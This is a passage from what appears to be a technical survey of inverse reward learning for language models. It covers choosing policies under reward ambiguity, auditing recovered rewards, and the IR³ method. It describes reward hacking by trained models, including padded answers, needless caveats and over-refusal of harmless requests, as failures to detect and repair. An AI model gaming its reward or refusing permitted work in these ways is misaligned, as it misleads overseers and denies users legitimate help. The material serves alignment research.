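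Bou and colleagues also treat the match with the ground-truth run as strong evidence that they recovered the model's true objective. But incorrect candidate rewards could also produce this match, as they could the near-even contests that Beigi and colleagues reported. The match is better evidence that the later rewards are usable at that strength of optimisation on similar prompts.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

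The posterior covers only rewards that are weighted sums of one frozen model's features. As data accumulate, it narrows around the weights that fit best, even if they fit poorly.

Suppose an expert avoids direct insults but quotes insults as readily as before. Researchers fit a reward whose only feature is whether a text contains an insult, using 10,000 pairs that each have one text with an insult and one without. The expert wrote the insult-free text in 88% of the pairs with direct insults, which corresponds to a penalty of 2, and in 50% of the pairs with quoted insults, which corresponds to no penalty. If 90% of the insults are direct, the posterior is centered on a penalty of 1.67, with a standard deviation of 0.03. That penalty is too low for direct insults and much too high for quoted ones. With 100 times as much data, the posterior would have the same center and a standard deviation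 of 0.003.

Splitting the entropy wouldn't reveal the problem. All the plausible weights agree, so epistemic uncertainty is almost zero, and the poor predictions for quotations count as label noise. Low epistemic uncertainty means only that the rewards *in the model* agree.

Repeating the recovery with representations from several frozen models is one way to look beyond a single set of features. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more when they came from different pretraining runs. A posterior over the weights on one model's features leaves out that source of disagreement. Agreement across models would be more reassuring than low variance within one, though the models could still share errors.

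Bou and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that linear rewards over frozen features are restrictive for complex behaviour, and that weak features can hide the structure of a task and make the reward harder to identify. They also note that they used a toxicity classifier in place of human judgement and that their models were small to mid-sized. Their proposed remedies include non-linear rewards, richer features, and active data collection guided by uncertainty.

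Richer rewards would include more of the possible explanations, but more of them would usually fit the same pairs. A wider posterior would then be correct, even though it would look worse by the log-determinant.

Another proposal is a prior that favours sparse weights, so that only a few features matter. This could help when the true reward depends on only a few of the model's features. In the example of insults and informal spelling, though, putting the whole penalty on insults is as sparse as putting it all on spelling. The exact posterior would have two peaks. A mean-field Gaussian has only one, so it would tend to fit one of the two and have a small variance.

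## Choosing a policy when several rewards remain possible

A developer with several rewards that fit the evidence still has to train a single policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Four common rules instead take the whole candidate set into account.

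### Four rules, three completions

Let $r_1,\dots,r_k$ be the candidate rewards for one prompt, $\bar r(y)$ the average of their scores for completion $y$, and $s^2(y)$ the variance of those scores.

| Rule | Completion it selects |
|---|---|
| Average | the $y$ that maximises $\bar r(y)$ |
| Average minus spread | the $y$ that maximises $\bar r(y) - \lambda s^2(y)$ |
| Worst case | the $y$ that maximises $\min_i r_i(y)$ |
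| Minimax regret | the $y$ that minimises $\max_i\,[\max_{y'} r_i(y') - r_i(y)]$ |

Regret is how much less a choice earns than the best choice under the same reward. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines minimax regret for any set of feasible rewards, and *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies it to tasks that may also differ in how the environment responds. The worst-case and regret rules need only the set of candidate rewards, while the other two also need a probability for each candidate.

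Suppose two equally probable rewards remain. The first gives completions A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 2 and 3.

| Completion | Scores | Average | Variance | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0, 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 3 |

All four rules pick B. Now subtract 3 from every score the first reward gives. Preference data can't detect this change.

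| Completion | Scores | Average | Variance | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | −1, 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −3, 3 | 0 | 9 | −3 | 3 |

Averaging and minimax regret still select B, but the worst-case rule now selects A, as does the average minus λ times the variance if λ is above about 0.22.

### Rewards need an anchor

The rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered show how large this effect could be. On their 18 example texts, the "poor" 70M reward gives scores more than 400 points higher than the "good" one. A worst-case rule applied to the two would therefore use only the good reward. Subtracting 500 points from the poor reward would make the same rule use only the poor one.

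The remedy is to anchor the rewards before combining them. The developer chooses a reference completion $y_0$ for each prompt and subtracts its score:

$$\tilde r_i(x,y) = r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_0(x))$$

This removes the arbitrary constants, but the choice of anchor affects the result. In the example, the worst-case rule selects whichever of A, B and C is the anchor. The anchor always scores zero, so another completion can beat it only if every candidate reward scores that completion higher. The anchor should therefore be a response the developer would be content to keep, such as a polite refusal or a typical output of the baseline.

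In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied this problem with a simulated robot. Its designer had specified a reward for grass, dirt and a target but had forgotten that lava might exist. The robot inferred a distribution over the rewards the designer might have meant and planned for the worst of them, which kept it out of the lava far more often than following the specified reward literally. In preliminary tests of three reference points, the average features of the training environment worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the test environment resembled the training one, and expect the right reference point to vary.

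Minimax regret applies the worst-case rule after subtracting each reward's own highest score, so adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the choice of policy. Averaging the rewards doesn't require this subtraction, because a constant shifts every policy's average by the same amount. Some rewards already have a fixed reference point. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a reward model fitted to labels on single texts has no free constant.

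The scale of each reward is a separate choice. If the second reward in the original example gave 0, 20 and 30 instead of 0, 2 and 3, the average and minimax regret would select C, the worst-case rule would select B, and the average minus half the variance would select A. Rewards fitted to the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula share a scale because they all estimate the true reward divided by β. Rewards from max-margin fits or from different experts generally don't. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation on the baseline's texts gives them a common scale, but it also magnifies any reward that barely distinguishes those texts.

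### Regret under a KL penalty

When training includes a KL penalty, regret has to count the penalty too. By the identity derived earlier, the regret of a policy $\pi$ under reward $r_i$ is then $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i^*)$, where $\pi_i^*$ is the optimal policy for $r_i$. Minimax regret looks for the policy that minimises the largest of these divergences. The divergence is convex in $\pi$, so a standard minimax theorem applies and gives

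$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)\Big)$$

with non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The developer therefore trains on a weighted average of the candidates. If there are two candidates, the right weights make their regrets equal.

In the earlier example, insults always came with informal spelling. One candidate reward takes 2 points off for insults and nothing for informal spelling, and the other does the reverse. With β = 0.5, the regrets are as follows.

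| Points for an insult and for informal spelling | Regret if only insults matter | Regret if only spelling matters |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0 and −2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| −1 and −1 (plain average) | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| −1.09 and −0.91 (minimax regret) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Hedging is much better than training on the wrong candidate, and here the plain average does nearly as well as minimax regret. The drawback of hedging is that it makes friendly informal messages less common. They make up about 11% of the output under the minimax-regret policy, compared with 30% before training and 43% under the reward that penalises only insults.

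### Putting a number on the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues' test, described earlier, gives a yes-or-no answer to whether ambiguity matters for a given use. Lazzati and Metelli replace it with a quantity. They define a loss $\mathcal L(r,x)$ for choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$. If $x$ is a policy that has to earn as much reward as possible, this loss is the regret. If $x$ is a prediction, the loss is its error. With $\mathcal R$ for the candidate set, they propose choosing the $x$ that attains

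$$\mathcal I = \min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathcal L(r,x)$$

The *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the intended use, $\mathcal I$, is the smallest loss anyone can guarantee without further evidence. It is 1 in the example with three completions. When $x$ is itself a reward, the best choice may lie outside the candidate set.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much more reward one given policy earns than another. It searches the candidate set of rewards for the largest difference $M$ and the smallest, $m$, then returns the midpoint $(M+m)/2$ as its estimate and $(M-m)/2$ as the largest possible error.

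Lazzati and Metelli demonstrate this on a toy road with 12 states, three actions and five steps, where the unknown reward consists of three numbers. After six pieces of feedback, the difference between two policies could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. That range includes zero, so the feedback didn't settle which policy was better. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An arbitrary reward from the candidate set could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

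The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the error exceeds $\mathcal I$ by at most a chosen tolerance. The data and computation required grow polynomially with the number of states. The theorem assumes that the feedback is correct and that at least one reward satisfies all of it with some margin.

Language-model training differs greatly from this setting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, each a separate state. Rob-ReL also treats every comparison as a strict constraint, so a single wrong label can exclude the true reward, and pairs of expert and baseline texts contain many wrong labels. Finally, it compares two existing policies rather than training a new one.

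The idea can still be useful for rewards that are weighted sums of a few features, because comparing two policies then requires only the average features of their outputs. In the insult example, retraining on the spelling reward lowered the share of insults from 30% to 20% and the share of informal texts from 50% to 2%. If the two weights add up to −2 and neither is positive, the retrained model's average score is between 0.19 and 0.96 points higher. The retrained model is therefore better under every reward in that set, so a developer choosing only between the two models doesn't need more evidence. But if the true reward might include a bonus of more than half a point for informal spelling, the retrained model could be worse.

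### Penalising disagreement in language models

The early experiments with language models used ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), varying only the random initialisation of the last layer and the order of the data. They used Gao and colleagues' setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, but in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

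With best-of-12,500 selection, combining the scores raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to over-optimisation, while the worst-case rule and the variance penalty did not. In PPO training, these two rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

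The variance penalty helped because it kept the policy closer to texts on which the five reward models agreed. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their average, but only by about 20% with the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference labels, found less benefit from using the lowest of the reward models' scores.

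A Bayesian reward model can estimate the spread without an ensemble. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) fitted one reward model with 70 million parameters and approximated the posterior by a normal distribution around the fitted weights. They subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from each score and used the result to choose among 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Both penalties helped considerably, with little difference between them. Yang and colleagues demonstrated the benefit for best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the policy. A posterior centred on one fitted reward also can't represent a very different reward that fits equally well.

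#### Fewer bad training runs

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) asked how often training leaves a model worse than it started. They trained ten identically configured reward models and used the average of their scores as the reward. They multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its scores, rather than subtracting that variance from the average, so that the policy would move less where the reward models disagreed. They then trained GPT-2 80 times with this method and 80 times with ordinary PPO, and scored the results with a larger reward model.

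| Measure | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share of runs that ended below the starting model | 29% | 5% |

The averages do not differ significantly, so the benefit was more consistent results. In six further experiments with other models, the share of bad runs also fell, in the best case from 36% to 7% and in the weakest from 48% to 41%. These six experiments are weaker evidence because reward hacking exploits texts that are consistently overrated, and they contained none. A language model gave each text a range of scores, the training reward was a random draw from that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint.

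The paper gives the optimal policy for this method as proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\hat R/\beta\sigma^2)$, where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward and $\sigma^2$ its variance. This can't be right in general, because adding a constant to every score would change the policy, although it raises every policy's average score equally. Solving the stated problem gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{\hat R(y)-\mu}{\beta\,\sigma^2(y)} - 1\Big)$$

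where $\mu$ makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. The corrected formula doesn't depend on where the average score has its zero. However, the variance still depends on how the ten reward models are anchored relative to one another.

#### How large should the penalty be?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive three of the rules from one formula. For a response whose reward $r$ has distribution $p$, they propose the score

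$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb E_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The score approaches the average as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so a smaller β gives a larger penalty for variance.

The simple version can be very inaccurate when the distribution isn't normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 3 points and two give it −1. With β = 0.25, the full formula gives −0.6, but the simple version gives −2.9, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71% for five reward models, and the same error formula gives 47% for ten.

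The paper contains no experiments, and its default penalty is far from what has worked in practice. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with a variance weight of 0.1 and a KL penalty weight of 0.01. At that KL weight, the formula gives a variance weight of 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that hand-tuned weights may compensate for badly calibrated variances, and they allow β to take a different value in each of its two roles.

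#### Where the spread comes from

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the worst-case rule can become a spread penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers all weight vectors within an ellipsoid around the fitted one. A text's lowest score under these vectors is its fitted score minus a multiple of its distance from the training data. The paper then measures that distance from a reference vector, which is another form of anchoring. Standardising the features in Bou and colleagues' method has a similar effect. It places zero at the average training text, so a penalty on their reward variance would pull the policy towards that average regardless of the prompt.

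According to the overview in *RewardUQ* (2026), reward models that predict their own variance capture noise in the labels, and methods based on the gap between two scores don't model uncertainty about the true reward. A penalty based on either could therefore fail to account for disagreement between the candidate rewards.

Large ensembles need a lot of memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Recovered rewards mostly avoid this problem because they are often linear layers on one frozen model, and evaluating hundreds of such layers is almost as fast as evaluating one. But Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles that differed only in the last layer brought limited gains.

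### What caution costs

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the ideal penalty for best-of-n selection. The penalised score should never exceed the true reward, and it should nearly equal the true reward for good responses. Selection picks the response with the highest penalised score, and that response's true reward is at least as high as its score. The selected response is therefore about as good as the best of the good responses, or better. If the penalty is too large for good responses, a safe but mediocre response can win.

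Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their cautious robot avoids lava, but it would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if its designer had never mentioned gold. A detoxified language model could similarly avoid a helpful answer in an unfamiliar style. The worst-case rule is the most vulnerable to this problem, because one badly fitted reward in the set can lower the score of any response.

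None of the four rules helps if the right reward is missing from the set. Completion B had the same score under both candidates, so its variance was zero. If B is an insult that neither candidate penalizes, every rule still selects it in the original example, and the variance penalty makes it look safest. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed this way when all their members rewarded longer summaries. Lazzati and Metelli's bound also assumes that the true reward is in the candidate set.

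### Comparisons that separate the candidates

More evidence is worth collecting when the smallest guaranteed loss is too high and someone can answer a question on which the candidate rewards disagree. It is worth asking more questions about a reward that will train several models than about one meant for a single mild use. Hedging makes more sense when nobody can answer the questions or when the remaining regret is small.

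In the original example with A, B and C, choosing B earns 2 points under either candidate. If an annotator compares A with C and follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of choosing A is 95% under the first reward and 5% under the second. If the developer then picks the best completion given the answer, the expected reward rises to 2.86. Comparing A with B raises it only to 2.42, because the chances of choosing A, 73% and 12%, are closer together.

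The best pairs are therefore those where the candidates disagree about the *difference* between two scores. Disagreement about a single score can be misleading, since it may come entirely from the arbitrary constants. For a linear reward with posterior covariance Σ, the relevant quantity is

$$\big(\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_2)\big)^\top\,\Sigma\,\big(\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_2)\big)$$

A diagonal approximation to Σ could again pick the wrong pairs.

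In the insult example, the most informative comparison pairs a formal insult with a friendly informal message. If only insults matter, annotators choose the friendly message 88% of the time, while the spelling reward predicts 12%. On average, three such comparisons make the right reward a hundred times more probable than the spelling reward, and about 14 do the same against the reward that penalises insults and informal spelling equally. The earlier pairs, which varied only the insult, needed about 14 and 70 comparisons respectively. But those pairs hold everything else constant, whereas an insult and a friendly message may also differ in topic or length, so a developer should use some of both kinds of pair.

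A developer can find useful pairs in real text by taking 16 or 64 responses to the same prompt, finding the one each candidate reward scores highest, and comparing those top responses where they differ. This focuses the comparisons on disagreements that would change the output. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a related method in which the designer chooses from a small set of possible rewards and the algorithm updates a posterior after each answer.

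A developer can use the two models' probabilities to find out what the expert learned, but people have to judge which reward is desirable.

The answers can also show that none of the candidate rewards is right. If annotators compare A with C 20 times and choose each 10 times, neither candidate is plausible, since both assign that result a probability of about one in 150 million. The developer then needs new features or a different model of how people choose, because reweighting the old candidates cannot explain the answers.

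## Auditing what a recovered reward responds to

A recovered reward can rank nearly every held-out pair correctly and still penalise the wrong feature, because all the candidate rewards fit such pairs equally well. An audit needs texts on which the candidates might disagree, because it tests what the reward model responds to and what happens when a developer optimises it.

### Comparing refitted rewards

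An auditor can start by repeating the recovery with other random seeds, other samples of pairs and another frozen model's features. This needs only the original evidence and some computation, but the results are hard to compare. Two rewards can give very different scores and still rank every text the same way, if one is a positive multiple of the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can also be nearly equal and rank all policies in opposite orders, as a reward and its exact negative do when all the scores are tiny.

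Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores harmless differences. It removes any shaping from both rewards, calculates their correlation ρ over a chosen collection of situations, and converts this into

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping, offset or scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites.

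For a reward that scores finished responses, removing the shaping means subtracting each prompt's average score, and skipping this step can reverse the result. Suppose one reward scores two answers to a first prompt 0 and 1, and two answers to a second prompt 10 and 11. Another reward scores the same answers 1 and 0, and 11 and 10. The two rewards disagree about which answer to each prompt is better. Their correlation is 0.98 before the prompt averages are subtracted and −1 afterward.

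#### The choice of texts

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to make EPIC, their own measure of the distance between rewards, fail. In a simulated maze, Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward on three collections of routes, and the true return of a policy trained on that reward.

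| Reward | Random routes | Expert's routes | Mixed routes | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |

On the expert's routes, Mirage appears 2,000 times closer to the true reward than the preference-based reward does, even though the preference-based reward trained a much better policy. Only the mixed routes revealed the problem with Mirage, because they often passed the wall as the expert did and then strayed from the goal. An auditor of language models could try something similar by having the expert begin a response and the baseline finish it, or the other way round.

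The last row shows that a reward recovered by IRL can be adequate for the policy trained alongside it but useless for another. Adversarial IRL trains a policy together with the reward, and that policy earned −5.05, slightly better than a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward did very badly.

The one-in-a-million completion discussed earlier causes the same problem. On the baseline's own texts, the EPIC distance between the correct and faulty rewards is only 0.005. Weighting the three kinds of completion equally raises the distance to 0.81, but an auditor must already know about the rare kind to do this.

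Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits the loss from optimising the wrong one. The limit is proportional to the largest factor by which optimisation makes any situation more common than in the test collection. In this example the factor can reach a million, so the limit can be tens of thousands of points, even though no policy could lose more than one.

#### Stronger guarantees, noisy estimates

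The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues also remove differences that matter only when an action's outcome is uncertain. They are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Skalse and Abate adopt the same two requirements in their work on wrong behavioural models. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

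Estimates of the distance between two rewards can be far too large when they are based on samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, but the true distance is zero. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The estimates were still in the right order, so an auditor can use them by measuring a known equivalent and a random reward alongside the refits.

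When no ground-truth reward exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the fitted rewards by distance and trusting the larger groups more. Agreement is weak evidence that a recovered reward is right, because all the refits are trained on the same pairs and can share an error, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with ensembles. Disagreement is more informative. If two refits predict held-out pairs equally well but rank a set of new texts differently, the evidence doesn't determine how to score those texts.

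### Editing one attribute at a time

Comparing the average scores of texts with and without insults doesn't reliably show whether a reward responds to insults, because the insulting texts may also contain more typos. Asking a language model to remove only the insults is a partial fix, since language models tend to tidy up other things too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. For a text $y$ that has the attribute, they estimate its effect on the reward as

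$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts it back. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so its habitual corrections cancel.

The researchers tested this on film reviews, adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. One misspelt review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero, and the average effect measured this way stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

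For several leading reward models, the simple averages gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. One of these models was designed to reduce another's biases, including its preference for long answers. By RATE's estimate, the redesigned model had improved less than the simple averages suggested and may have begun to penalise complexity.

RATE is affordable, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60. But it assumes the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions, which may not be true for toxicity. Suppose the rewriter always uses formal spelling in polite texts but uses informal spelling in 60% of the insults it writes. If a reward subtracts 2 points for informal spelling and nothing for insults, RATE would wrongly estimate a 1.2-point penalty for insults. An auditor should therefore check the spelling of the rewrites too.

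Reber and colleagues also recommend deciding whether the effect of adding an attribute or of removing it is the one that matters, because the two can differ. For example, in Joselowitz and colleagues' edited comments, adding swearing to one comment changed the 70M reward's score far more than removing an insult from another, though other changes in wording may have contributed.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct estimate of what a reward responds to does not show how a policy trained on that reward will behave. In a study by Tien and colleagues, for instance, a spinning robot arm exploited a reward that put little weight on speed.

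### Searching for shortcuts nobody listed

RATE tests only attributes that the auditor thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for other attributes that text classifiers rely on. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. A statistical test keeps only the patterns that are associated with a label in both of two separate parts of the data. Language models then edit a pattern out of sample texts and check that the meaning has stayed the same, while the code confirms that the pattern is gone. If the classifier's prediction shifts, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

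On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the search found ten patterns. Six contained identity terms, which covered all eight groups in the dataset's labels except "male" and "female". Others were derogatory language, interjections and the frequency of second-person pronouns, so a similar confusion between insults and the word "you" appears in real toxicity data. A simpler ranking of single words by their association with toxicity returned only insults.

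Editing the texts showed that two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on all ten patterns, though the editor often had to remove several at once. When it removed only one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

The editing step is necessary because a pattern can be common in the data without influencing the model. In a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when one pattern was present, yet neither classifier used it. On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns that could be tested affected the classifier.

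An auditor still has to judge which patterns are errors, because some are intended. A toxicity reward should respond to derogatory language, for example. The search also misses patterns that a line of code can't express, such as implied insults.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to preference data for reward models, but did not test a reward model on the patterns they found. To audit a recovered reward, the auditor could label each text with the model that wrote it. The search would then list patterns that distinguish the expert's texts from the baseline's, and the auditor could score edited texts to see which of those patterns each candidate reward uses.

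### Reading what an optimised model writes

The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward, or use the reward to select the best of many responses, and read the result. This is how Bou and colleagues discovered the fragments their first-round reward produced. Gleave and colleagues describe two ways the test can mislead. Training can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward, which makes a good reward look bad. A bad reward can also pass. If people prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B, the policy chooses A and the error goes unnoticed. In a new setting where A is unavailable, the policy chooses C, the worst option.

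Starting with weak optimisation takes few resources and limits the damage, but it can hide the problem. At β = 1, the rare completion from the earlier example has only an 8% chance of appearing in 1,000 outputs. At β = 0.5, it almost certainly appears among them, but someone who read 100 at random would miss it about 60% of the time. Reading the highest-scoring outputs first would reveal it immediately, because it scores 5 and nothing else scores above 1. With several prompts, the auditor should subtract each prompt's average score before sorting. The test also needs to include optimisation at least as strong as the developer plans to use.

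#### Dialects and identity groups

Average results conceal errors that affect some groups more than others. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT classified 92.6% of the CivilComments test set correctly. The researchers also split the comments into 16 groups by toxicity and the identity mentioned. In the worst group, BERT's accuracy was 59.0%, and that of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained model, was 55.7%.

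For each group, an audit should report errors on harmless and toxic texts separately. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two versions of the same BERT repair, one based on the nine patterns that had each affected the model individually and the other based on single words. For all eight identities, the pattern-based version was more accurate on harmless comments mentioning the identity and less accurate on toxic ones. It would wrongly flag fewer comments from people who mention their own identity, but miss more of the abuse aimed at them.

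Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups worked better, raising accuracy in the worst group to 71.8%. This is encouraging for recovered rewards, because many of them are a single layer on a frozen model, but the method requires human labels of toxicity.

For dialect, the auditor needs matched texts that differ in little else, preferably written by people, since automatic translations can read awkwardly.

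### IR³: diagnosing and repairing a recovered reward

IR³, which Beigi and colleagues published in February 2026, combines recovery, audit and repair. It needs samples from the expert and the baseline, plus roughly 100 to 500 examples of known reward hacking.

For each prompt, the reward network sees one expert response $y_E$ and four baseline responses $y_1,\dots,y_4$, and training maximises

$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_E)}}{e^{R(x,y_E)} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

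This is the probability the model assigns to the correct guess about which response the expert wrote. The baseline's probabilities and the prompt constant $Z(x)$ cancel, so neither has to be calculated.

Beigi and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the baseline and trained experts on five known reward models. They then used a 98-million-parameter network to recover each reward from 50,000 contrastive pairs.

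| Ground-truth reward | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap of top-scoring 10% | Win rate of retrained policy against expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

These results are good, but the table contradicts the paper's introduction, which claims a correlation of at least 0.89 and win rates within two points of 50% for every reward. If the correlations pool answers to different prompts, they also include arbitrary constants for each prompt. Doubling the data to 100,000 pairs left the rank correlation at 0.89. This would happen if the remaining disagreement concerned texts about which the pairs provide little information, but also if the expert was imperfectly trained.

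Beigi and colleagues also cite the small KL divergence between the retrained policies and the experts, 0.021 to 0.034. But in their comparison of methods, the baseline before any reward training has a divergence of only 0.046 from the expert and wins just 18.2% of comparisons against it. If 0.046 were the divergence over whole responses, a judge could prefer the expert at most about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The figures are therefore probably averages per token, which add up over a long answer. The win rates are better evidence that the recovered rewards work.

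#### The hacking score

The next step is a sparse autoencoder, which splits the reward network's last internal layer into features. The reward becomes a sum of contributions $\omega_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $\omega_i$ is its weight. Each feature then gets a hacking score:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

$\bar H_i$ is the feature's average contribution on the hacked examples, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary texts. IR³ flags features with a positive $\bar H_i$ and a score above 2.

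For experts that had learned to pad their answers, this flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o's summaries grouped into elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and list-like padding. For experts that refused too much, it flagged 19, including refusal templates and hedging. The total contribution of the flagged features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward's score and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules. Neither alternative was trained on the labelled hacked examples, so a classifier trained on them would have been a fairer comparison. The abstract also includes a claim of more than 90% precision in identifying hacking features, but that figure isn't in any of the published tables.

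The weight $\omega_i$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the hacking score, so its size cancels. A feature that adds a hundredth of a point gets the same score as one that adds two points, if the two are equally active. The score therefore measures how unusual a feature's activity is in hacked text, not how much reward the feature adds.

A very common feature also can't be flagged. If a feature contributes the same amount whenever it is active, and is active in a share $p$ of ordinary texts, its score can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is below 2 whenever $p$ is above 20%. A bias that appears in a quarter of all answers would not be flagged, even if every hacked example had it.

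#### Four repairs

Beigi and colleagues then fine-tune the expert in one of four ways. Method A drops the flagged features from the reward, and method B subtracts their contribution as a penalty. Method C drops them and caps their average contribution, adjusting the penalty automatically. Method D samples 16 responses per prompt, keeps the best one under method B's reward if its flagged contribution is low enough, and fine-tunes on the kept responses without reinforcement learning.

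| Method | Ground-truth reward | Gap between proxy and ground truth | Win rate at equal length | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| A, drop | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| B, penalise | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| C, cap | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
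| D, select and fine-tune | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

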